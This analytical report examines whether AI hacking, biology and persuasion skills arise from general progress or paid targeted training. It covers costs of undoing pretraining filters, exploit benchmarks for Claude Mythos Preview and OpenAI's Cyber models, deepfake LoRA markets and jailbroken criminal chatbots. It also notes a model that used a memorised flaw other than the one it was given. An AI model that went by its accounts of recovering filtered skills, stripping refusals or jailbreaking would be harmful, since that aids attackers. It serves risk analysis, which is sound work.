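Maiwald and colleagues treat the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* as enough for full recovery and conclude that undoing the filter costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues say their models withstood those 10,000 steps, which makes the $50 computing cost a minimum. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, and they expect data to be the larger obstacle. The public dataset they trained on, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Even if an attacker could assemble something similar with expert help for tens of thousands of dollars, the data would cost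 hundreds of times as much as the computing. This obstacle is smaller for proteins and genomes because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

Filtering also removes facts more thoroughly than it removes the ability to use them. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Removing only part of the data may have no effect. OpenAI halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such cut.

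In the genome experiments, related data quickly became less useful as the relationship grew more distant. When Wei and colleagues held back one species and trained Evo 2 on others in the same genus, 50 steps were enough. When they held back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps improved predictions by about 20 per cent in one family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other. Predictions of mutations improved too, but the correlation of 0.16 is weak in absolute terms, although it is close to that of a comparable model trained without a filter. Nobody has trained an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so researchers can't say how much of the missing skill the extra training restored.

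Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training each protein model twice, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The pairs also directly test the by-product claim. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation with the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 in models trained with viral proteins. It rose by only 0.071 in those trained without them, or 36 per cent as much (range 13 to 60 per cent), although the two groups improved equally on other proteins. General progress therefore gave the models some skill with viruses that nobody had trained for, but probably less than half of what they would have gained with the viral data.

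Lawful training on a related task restored more of the skill. The researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, as anyone designing medicines might do. This closed 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one collection of viral tests and 33 per cent on another. So even if a developer carefully excludes viruses from the training data, a customer could recover a good part of the skill without using viral data. However, the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

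Larger models needed more computing to recover. The 3-billion-parameter model needed three to six times as much as the 650-million-parameter model, mainly because it uses about four times as much for each token. It also learned faster from each training step, but it had more to catch up on. If that trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost about $1,300 to $16,000. That is an extrapolation from two sizes of one kind of model, but even the higher figure would deter few serious buyers. All these scores measure how well a model predicts sequences or answers questions, and none of the studies tested whether it helps anyone produce a working pathogen.

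### Why money bought so much in some cases and so little in others

The persuasion experiments suggest a way to compare these results. Choosing the best of several replies helps only if some replies are better than others and the grader can tell which. If the replies vary in a bell-shaped way, the expected gain from each choice is

gain = *E* × ρ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the replies' real effects, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and those effects. *E* depends on the number of replies and is 1.63 for 12, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Going from 12 replies to 100 takes about eight times as many replies and increases the gain by about 54 per cent. Doubling either ρ or σ would double the gain.

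The formula covers only a single choice between finished replies. But reinforcement learning depends on the same conditions, because it also works only when some attempts score better than others.

Heavy earlier training tends to reduce σ. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why their reward model did so little for commercial models, whose replies were probably more alike. OpenAI's difficulty in improving gpt-oss's hacking looks similar, since the company had already made most of the easy improvements when it trained the model for general agent work. A small gain from targeted training can therefore mean either that the skill is difficult or that earlier training had already produced most of the gains the method can achieve. The gpt-oss result on the professional challenges fits both explanations. The result on the simulated networks points to difficulty, because the model failed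 every time and so still had room to improve.

Filtering creates the opposite situation. The model has already had expensive general training that left out one subject, so the first training on that subject improves it a lot. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token. For the protein model with 3 billion parameters, that is about 5,700 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), which would cost roughly $19,000. Full recovery took at most 24 exaFLOP, or 0.4 per cent of that compute. The low cost of recovery is therefore a poor guide to what a buyer would have had to spend without that model.

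The quality of the grader, ρ, explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. The hacking experiment had by far the best grader, but its spending achieved the least. Predictions of how a stranger's political opinion will change are much noisier, yet using them still added 2.32 points. An accurate grader seems to be necessary for the rapid gains that demand gating predicts, but OpenAI's experiment shows that it isn't sufficient. With a poor grader, a buyer could spend a great deal on raising scores for predicted toxicity or protocol questions and still not have a model that helps in a laboratory.

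How far a model starts from a skill matters most at the extremes. Evo 2 needed less than an hour of computing to learn a new species from its relatives, but it made little progress on a new genus. In language models, the equivalent of a new genus may be an attack that requires a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes 20 steps about 12 per cent of the time, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. At 60 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. A modest improvement in general reliability, which companies also want in agents that do office work, can make a skill that was out of reach easy to train.

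## How hacking skill arrived in released models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits for them. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it only to selected businesses and open-source developers, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Outsiders don't know exactly how Anthropic trained it, and people who looked at the same test results disagreed about where its hacking skill came from.

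### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to write exploits. To support their view that this skill was a by-product, Carlini and colleagues compare the model with an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.6, on Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. When the researchers asked it to turn these flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained control of a processor register, a common step towards a working exploit, in 29 more cases.

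A second test used about a thousand open-source projects and graded each crash from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once, its highest result, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten targets.

Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The simplest version of the by-product claim doesn't easily explain this gap. If repairing a flaw and exploiting it draw on the same understanding, Opus 4.6 should have been able to do both, but it could hardly ever exploit one.

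One answer is that an exploit needs more correct steps in a row. Suppose each model made 400 attempts on Firefox, so that success rose from 0.5 to 45 per cent. If an exploit takes 20 equally hard steps, the chance of getting each step right only has to rise from 77 to 96 per cent. If it takes ten, the rise is from 59 to 92 per cent. In both cases, errors at each step become five or six times rarer while exploits increase ninetyfold, though even that drop in errors is a lot to expect from one round of general improvement.

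Beren Millidge, the AI researcher whose blog post argued for demand gating, guesses that Mythos Preview was the first model whose developer seriously used reinforcement learning to teach it to attack and defend software. He also guesses that most of the improvement came from this training.

His main evidence is that the gains were huge in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller almost everywhere else. He thinks a larger base model brings broad but modest improvement, so a spike in one skill usually means the developer built training tasks for it. He draws the same conclusion from the model's sudden improvement at tracing paths through very long lists of random codes, a test that resembles tasks developers can easily generate for training.

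He also thinks Anthropic had everything it needed to train models to hack. Models could practise on the many open-source programs online, and attacks are easy to grade. Anthropic already had the tools for training models to write code, and its safety staff had spent years building hacking tests that the company could convert into training environments.

Anthropic's account of its testing shows that it could have trained for hacking skill. The researchers used a tool that detects memory errors so reliably that all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox from Opus 4.6 were real. The five severity tiers would also keep reinforcement learning from stalling, because a model that never completes an exploit could still earn a reward for a more serious crash. That doesn't mean Anthropic did train for the skill, and an explicit denial from people who would know deserves more weight than an inference from a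 table of scores.

Another weakness of the inference is that intensive training in ordinary programming would also produce uneven gains, with the largest in the skills closest to programming. Millidge thinks such training prepared the model to learn hacking, so he and Anthropic disagree only about whether a separate stage followed.

Anthropic and Millidge might both be right. A developer could train a model to reproduce and repair security flaws without ever rewarding it for an exploit. Anthropic could then truthfully deny explicitly training for exploits, even if security tasks had produced the jump in hacking skill, as Millidge claims.

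A list of the training environments would settle much of this question. A stronger test would be for Anthropic to repeat the later training from the same base model without any security tasks. If the new model still wrote exploits about as well, the skill was a by-product. A test that needs less compute would compare copies of the model saved during training. Anthropic's account would be supported if exploit skill climbed steadily alongside coding skill, and Millidge's if it jumped soon after security tasks were added.

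dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a UK AI Security Institute simulation of an attack on a company network, and that the institute concluded the recent gains were not confined to one model family. If two companies got similar results without coordinating, that is some indirect evidence of a shared cause, such as better training in code. But both companies could also have decided to train for security at about the same time, because both sell to programmers and run hacking tests.

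### How unusual was the jump?

In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), researchers combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Epoch's indices of this kind start from a simple assumption about how a model's ability relates to its score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *H*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *H* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. A fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, so models that took different tests can be compared.

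The formula also explains why some commentators said after the announcement that GPT-5.5 was just as good a hacker as Mythos Preview. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability matches a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73. On a benchmark four units easier, the same improvement raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent. Many of the tests in those early comparisons were too easy to show much difference between the models, and the gap widened once harder tests appeared.

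Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Seven months is a large lead in this field, but on the same trend a developer relying on general progress alone would have reached the same level before the end of the year. If Anthropic did pay for targeted training, that training brought the skill forward by about half a year. This supports the weak form of the demand claim, which is about timing, much better than the strong form.

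The confusion about GPT-5.5 also arose because some of the published tests had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. If the two versions share a base model, as seems likely, pretraining cannot explain the difference, and a good part of the exploit skill came from the training Anthropic did in between. This supports Millidge on the importance of post-training, but it doesn't show whether that training involved security.

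The index mostly measures exploit writing. To measure flaw-finding, Epoch had to rely on public records, which show an even more striking change. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations exceeded their 2025 average by 142 per cent in April and by 262 per cent in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand times for under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. At that price, $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. Anyone who funded that many with an older model would also have found a lot of flaws.

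Two other observations suggest that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. And when Mythos Preview examined curl, heavily audited networking software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lay more in judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms, partly because a model that can write an exploit can use it to test whether a suspected flaw is real.

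There were two kinds of demand in the spring of 2026: payment to give a model a skill, and payment to use a skill that a model already has. The second kind can produce a surge in attacks or discovered flaws without any change in the models.

### OpenAI's general and specialised models

OpenAI's releases later in the year come closer to an experiment, because the company sold both general models and versions of them it had trained further for security work. In August it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. It released its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, and GPT-6 Cyber, built on Astra, in November. Only approved customers can use the specialised versions.

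ExploitGym is the benchmark with the most useful scores. The version described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux operating system and V8, which runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It gets credit only if it runs its own code on the target and retrieves a secret. A second model checks that it used the intended flaw.

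| Model | Kind | ExploitGym score | Exploits, out of 869 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialised | 32.1% | about 279 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 42.4% | about 368 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialised | 48.5% | about 421 |

The scores for the specialised models come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), and Astra's from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column shows each score multiplied by the number of challenges.

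On ExploitGym, the new general model beat the old specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by 10.3 percentage points, and specialised training then added another 6.1. The new general model therefore accounted for 63 per cent of the 16.4-point gain from one specialist to the next. This probably understates its share. A fairer comparison is with the previous general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored lower than GPT-5.6-Cyber, so the gain from one general model to the next was larger than 10.3 points.

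ExploitGym's creators told Epoch that only 60 to 70 per cent of its flaws allow an attacker to run code at all, which complicates the comparison. If the figure is 65 per cent, the three models solved about 49, 65 and 75 per cent of the solvable challenges, and the last few points were harder to gain than the first. The new general model raised the odds of success on these challenges 1.9-fold, and specialisation raised them 1.6-fold. Specialised training looks better by this measure, but its effect is still smaller than that of the new general model.

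It made a somewhat larger difference on another new test, in which models look for flaws in web applications without seeing the source code. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3 per cent of the flaws and Astra found 32.0 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release.

GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, nearly six times the 166 that GPT-5.6 Sol managed with the same tools. This is OpenAI's most impressive result, but it is harder to interpret because the comparison skips the two models in between. The increase combines the effects of a new generation, specialised training and a greater willingness to comply, so crediting it all to specialised training would greatly overstate that training's effect.

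### What specialised training bought

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at tasks such as building exploits and to refuse less, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The training had a far clearer effect on refusals than on skill. On requests involving advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol complied only 2.0 per cent of the time even for approved defenders, for whom OpenAI switches off its outer filters. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had complied 57.3 per cent of the time, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

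The effect on skill was mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and at finding unknown flaws and judging how serious they were. It did worse on a test that also rewards a good written report, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. On ExploitBench, which leaves more of the browser's defences switched on, Sol came first when each model had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600. Customers who pay for a specialised model are therefore paying largely for fewer refusals. Similarly, most of the biology gains in OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment came from removing refusals and adding a browser.

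OpenAI's own risk ratings also support this, since specialised training did not raise the hacking rating in either of two model generations. The company rates hacking ability as Critical if a model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below, at High. Specialised training improved that model on some tasks but did not change its rating. In the next generation, the general model, Astra, reached Critical, and the specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, received the same rating.

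Specialised training seems to have had a bigger effect in an older pair of models. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95 per cent on ExploitGym and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 per cent. That 13.6-point gap is more than twice the gap between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. One explanation is that general training now provides more of the skill that used to come from specialised training, so specialised training makes less difference.

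But these scores can't be compared directly with the later ones. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 per cent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1, yet OpenAI found that the newer model was better when it tested the two together. By then OpenAI had moved ExploitGym into a new, more tightly isolated environment, which presumably made the test harder. When ExploitGym's creators tested GPT-5.5, it exploited 120 of 898 flaws, or 13 per cent, about half of what OpenAI reported for the same model. A difference of six points between two models therefore means little unless the same people tested both in the same way.

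### How general was the general model?

The comparison assumes that OpenAI didn't target hacking when it trained Astra. Astra's system card describes the training only in broad terms, as varied data followed by reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. The description mentions no security tasks, but the training may still have included them. Modern training mixes contain huge numbers of tasks, and puzzles that involve breaking into a program are an obvious choice. If Astra practised on thousands of them, part of the "general" gain came from targeted training.

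If Astra were simply more capable in general, its biology scores should have improved about as much as its hacking scores. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using results from OpenAI's system card and from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models on attacks against real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
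| CyScenarioBench: long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Evasion: tasks in Irregular's set of short challenges | 51% | 52% |
| Rebuilding biological AI models from published papers | 69% | 83% |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
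| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will form | 0.529 | 0.528 |

Astra got far better at breaking software but hardly improved in most of biology. One of the two biology tasks it did improve on, rebuilding AI models from papers, is mostly programming. Refusals don't explain the small gains in biology, since a version trained not to refuse scored only 0.45 on the coronavirus test.

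This looks like progress in software rather than in every skill, and it extended to hacking because hacking is done with software. Someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are by-products of useful ones would expect this, provided the useful skill is programming rather than general intelligence. The table is also consistent with demand gating, since programmers are the customers who pay. The two accounts disagree only about whether OpenAI also paid for security tasks, which can't be determined from the table.

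The flat score for evasion fits either account. Few buyers of coding assistants need a model that is good at avoiding security software, so there was little lawful demand for the skill and no closely related useful skill whose development would also have improved it. The evidence is weak, though, because the whole set has only 22 short challenges.

Memory explains some of the difference between generations. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses flaws that have been public for years. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra scored 39.0 per cent on it. Astra still did much better than Sol on the new flaws, so the improvement is real, but comparing generations on old flaws exaggerates it.

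Refusals are another confounder. A general model that refuses some of the tasks scores low on skills it may well have, so a specialist trained to comply will seem to have gained those skills. OpenAI also ran each model at its highest public setting for reasoning effort, and GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol, so some of the apparent benefit of specialised training may come from longer reasoning.

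The most serious gap in the evidence is that OpenAI has not published what it spent on Astra or on turning Astra into GPT-6 Cyber. Specialisation added fewer ExploitGym points than building the general model did, but if it cost 2 per cent as much, it added about 30 times as many points per dollar. For demand gating, the cost per point matters more than the size of the gain. But a low cost per point depended on already having Astra, and customers who wanted help with ordinary work had paid for that model.

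### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get into them on its own. The April version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, which imitates a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results on the hardest, which has stronger defences and no deliberate way in, so the model has to find its own.

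GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

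Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76 per cent, but even that would be a very large improvement on Sol, which never succeeded. The conditions were generous, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company's defenders might notice an intruder within five hours. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could do the same to a well-run company, but they don't explain why Sol failed.

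Neither model that solved Zero Energy was one of OpenAI's specialised security versions. This counts against the form of demand gating in which a skill stays roughly flat until a developer turns it into a product. Success in a long attack depends on general reliability, which customers outside security also pay for, so the result fits both difficulty gating and the by-product claim.

Other tests of Astra show the same persistence, but also its limits. OpenAI's security staff asked it to break into a widely used browser without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had an attack that worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber.

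Sol solved 14 per cent of Irregular's easy challenges, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones, so the difficulty labels, which rest on predictions, didn't describe what was hard for that model. Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 per cent respectively. Experts who sort hacking tasks by difficulty are evidently ranking what would be hard for a person, so it is risky to argue that a model is far from a skill because experts consider the skill advanced.

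### Do all skills rise together?

If general progress drives most skills, models that do well on one benchmark should do well on others, including those in different subjects, and they do. Epoch AI compared scores across many models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which means a typical benchmark accounts for about half of the variation in another (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

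This seems to favour general progress over targeted training, but less strongly than it first appears. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and they would be even if developers had taught every skill separately, provided that they spent more on each skill every year. Suppose scores on two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with a model's release date. The shared trend alone would then produce a correlation of 0.64 between them. The correlation that remains among models of the same date is

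(0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.25

The 0.8 figure is invented, but it shows how much of the apparent unity of skills could be due to time. A fairer test would compare models released within the same few months, but there are rarely enough of them.

Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, looked for patterns in the differences between models that a single measure of general ability doesn't explain. He found a second, much smaller dimension. Models at one end are good at carrying out long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images. He called the dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models sit so clearly at that end.

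Anthropic earns much of its money from programmers, so this is roughly what one would expect if customers influence the direction of progress more than its overall pace, as energy prices did with air conditioners. The smaller dimension may matter more for hacking than its size suggests, because attacking a network requires tool use and persistence over long tasks. A developer that favours these skills because programmers will pay for them is also moving its models towards hacking, even if no training task mentions security.

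## What developers, criminals and states pay for

Buyers who would pay to use a skill may not be willing to pay as much to create it. A fraudster may pay $50 a month for a model that writes his emails but have no interest in financing a better one. His money affects what models can do only if a developer spends some of it on training, or trains a model in the hope of earning more.

### The market for practice tasks

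Developers buy many of their reinforcement learning environments from outside suppliers. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that environments for mathematics and coding came first. Demand for mathematics environments may now be shrinking, because mathematics carries over less well to other skills. Coding is still a very large market, and one founder expected demand for office work environments to "explode" in 2026. Suppliers build imitations of programs such as Salesforce or Excel and add tasks like filing an expense report or updating a customer's record.

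| What the developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website to practise on | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for one quarter | six or seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

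In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That would buy between 500,000 and 5 million single tasks if it were all spent on them. This is still modest compared with the cost of chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

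These prices allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to train a model seriously for hacking. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss used only 264 hacking challenges, and a natural objection was that this was far too few. Ten thousand tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on, which would add $24 million. The total of $26 million to $44 million is less than a quarter of one per cent of OpenAI's projected computing budget, so a leading developer could easily afford it. The estimate assumes the developer already has a base model, and nobody outside the companies knows whether ten thousand tasks would be enough.

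Dangerous skills might improve without anyone paying for them directly, because several kinds of training task that developers already buy probably build those skills. Coding tasks have moved from fixing a single bug towards working as an engineer does, with a code repository, a list of open problems and a set of tools. A model that practises this learns to find its way around unfamiliar software, which an attacker also has to do. Office tasks increasingly involve working through many browser tabs and programs in sequence. An intruder who has stolen an employee's password also spends most of his time clicking through internal systems to find the right document. Some developers want tasks in which the model deals with a user over many turns, and a model that learns to keep a customer satisfied may also become more persuasive.

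Biology is a smaller part of the market. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, whose software laboratories use to plan and record experiments, and Barber and Denain think such partners often help create tasks. Practice with this software could improve a model's planning of experiments more than its troubleshooting at the bench, where OpenAI's retrained model was weakest. Developers pay for skill in AI research directly, rather than getting it as a by-product. Prime Intellect, a company that pays outsiders to build environments, has asked for tasks in which a model must train a small language model as fast as it can. Developers tend to build such tasks themselves, partly because they have the expertise and partly to keep their priorities secret, so this spending, which matters most for automated research, is the hardest for outsiders to see.

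Unless a developer pays extra for exclusive rights, a supplier can offer the same tasks to several developers, whose models may then gain the same skill within a few months of each other. When rival models improve at hacking at about the same time, the cause may be general progress, but the models may also have trained on the same tasks.

### Deepfakes made to order

Deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or recordings of real people, are the clearest case of demand for a harmful skill producing models built specifically to supply it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models labelled "celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image generators. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they examined more closely, on Civitai and the larger site Hugging Face, 96 per cent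 depicted women. Many carried labels that hinted at sexual use, although Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people. Some of the targets were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Most of these models are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that change what a large image model produces without altering its original weights. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer. At that speed, one computer running day and night could have trained every celebrity model on the site in about a year.

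Users can tip the makers in a virtual currency, but the deepfake models had received only about $1,500 altogether, or roughly four cents each. Civitai also let users post paid requests, called bounties. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 62 per cent asked for a LoRA, which is a reusable tool and not just a picture. The average payment was $5 to $6, and requesters awarded 84 per cent of the bounties. The paper confirms 323 requests for deepfakes, of which 289 targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, though requesters had good reason not to state a sexual purpose. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but the requests continued.

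The bounty system handled about $27,000 in total, not counting private payments. That would be too little to show up in economic statistics, yet it supplied thousands of made-to-order tools because each cost almost nothing to make. Some makers evidently worked for status or for their own use, and one user uploaded 975 celebrity models. Spending therefore greatly understates demand when hobbyists can meet it.

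But the timing depended on difficulty rather than demand, since people were faking sexual images with Photoshop long before they could use AI. Uploads of models for generating images of celebrities jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model that is easy to adapt. By December, 44 per cent of the Flux LoRAs newly uploaded to Civitai were for making deepfakes. Some of the jump may be remakes, since a LoRA made for one base model generally doesn't work on another. Even so, the demand existed before Flux, and meeting it depended on a base model that someone else had paid to develop.

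Safeguards preserve some of the difficulty. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, quote a seller who in 2023 charged $1 for a fake nude image and $8 for ten. They suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work, because few people will pay for an image that a free chatbot makes on request. By that measure, a price of zero would indicate that the safeguards had failed.

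### Criminal chatbots

Criminals will pay for a chatbot, at least while it is new. Sellers on hacking forums have offered chatbots for criminals since 2023. The best known, WormGPT, cost €60 to €100 a month, and Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) reports that it ran on GPT-J, a free open-weight model. *Malla* (2024), a study of 14 such services, traced 84 payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. They totalled $28,325 in less than two months, slightly more than all of Civitai's recorded bounties in over a year.

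It is harder to tell whether they will pay for training. In 2023, services that relied on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, were often cheaper than services whose makers had trained a model further. Buyers may have valued the training, or they may only have believed the advertisements. The jailbreak services also depended on models they did not control, and three closed when OpenAI retired those models.

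Since then, most of the sellers that researchers have examined have been resellers. The WormGPT variants of 2025 used xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, and a researcher at Cato Networks told The Record that the sellers had only given these models new instructions. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines Kriminal, a 2026 service that costs $12.99 to $99 a month and is advertised as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The website's code shows that the operators had no model of their own and used Grok as the main model, with others from Mistral and Meta for special tasks. In December 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies described the same practice on dark-web markets. According to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), sellers there pass off ordinary models to beginners as hacking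 tools. Subscriptions usually cost $20 to $50 a month.

Luciferus, which costs $35 to $75 a month on the Exploit forum, may be a partial exception. Its seller claims to have his own 120-billion-parameter model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos could not confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The seller also offers to train a private model on the customer's own data, at a negotiable price. That would be targeted training in the full sense, but there is no evidence yet of how many customers have accepted the offer.

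Sellers don't train a serious hacking model because their revenue wouldn't cover the cost. Kriminal claims 2,300 active users. If they all bought the most expensive plan, the service would take in about $2.7 million a year, a tenth of the lower cost estimate for ten thousand hacking tasks, and it would still have to pay xAI for the answers. Sellers can afford a small amount of training on an open-weight model, as the deepfake makers regularly do. But that gives them a specialised version of a weaker model, when they could resell a jailbroken version of a stronger one for the same subscription price.

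In 2009 the Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* that open criminal markets are full of cheats, which lowers what buyers will pay for goods they can't inspect. A beginner can't distinguish a retrained model from Grok under another name, so a seller who had paid for training could not charge much more than one who had not. Sellers also compete with free models. ThreatDown, cited by SiliconANGLE, counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their makers label "uncensored" or something similar. People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, though probably not for criminal purposes in most cases.

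Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence about buyers in nearly 98,000 forum discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, and later added a sample that ran to July 2026. Much of the talk about criminal chatbots was requests for free access. The researchers found hardly any accounts of someone successfully using one to write malware or learn hacking. The developers of one much-publicised chatbot admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Novices did better with the ready-made attack scripts that had circulated on these forums for years, and those who could already program used ordinary assistants. From January 2026 many of them took up Claude, overwhelmingly for routine code.

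Hughes and colleagues found that people on these forums used AI mainly for low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes, not for hacking. The security company Rapid7 says most buyers of FraudGPT, a criminal chatbot, use it to run frauds by imitating login pages, collecting details about victims, and writing messages without grammatical mistakes. But *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, divides fraud into six stages and finds only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000 in the stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money. Discussion of AI is concentrated in the earlier stages, where they gather tools and techniques.

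This evidence comes from forums that anyone can join, and a gang that had trained a good model would be unlikely to reveal it there. Hughes and colleagues answer that useful tools normally produce a visible trade in guides and add-ons, and they found none. That argument is fair for ordinary cybercrime but much weaker for a closed, well-funded group, which would have no reason to sell.

### Attacks that nobody carries out

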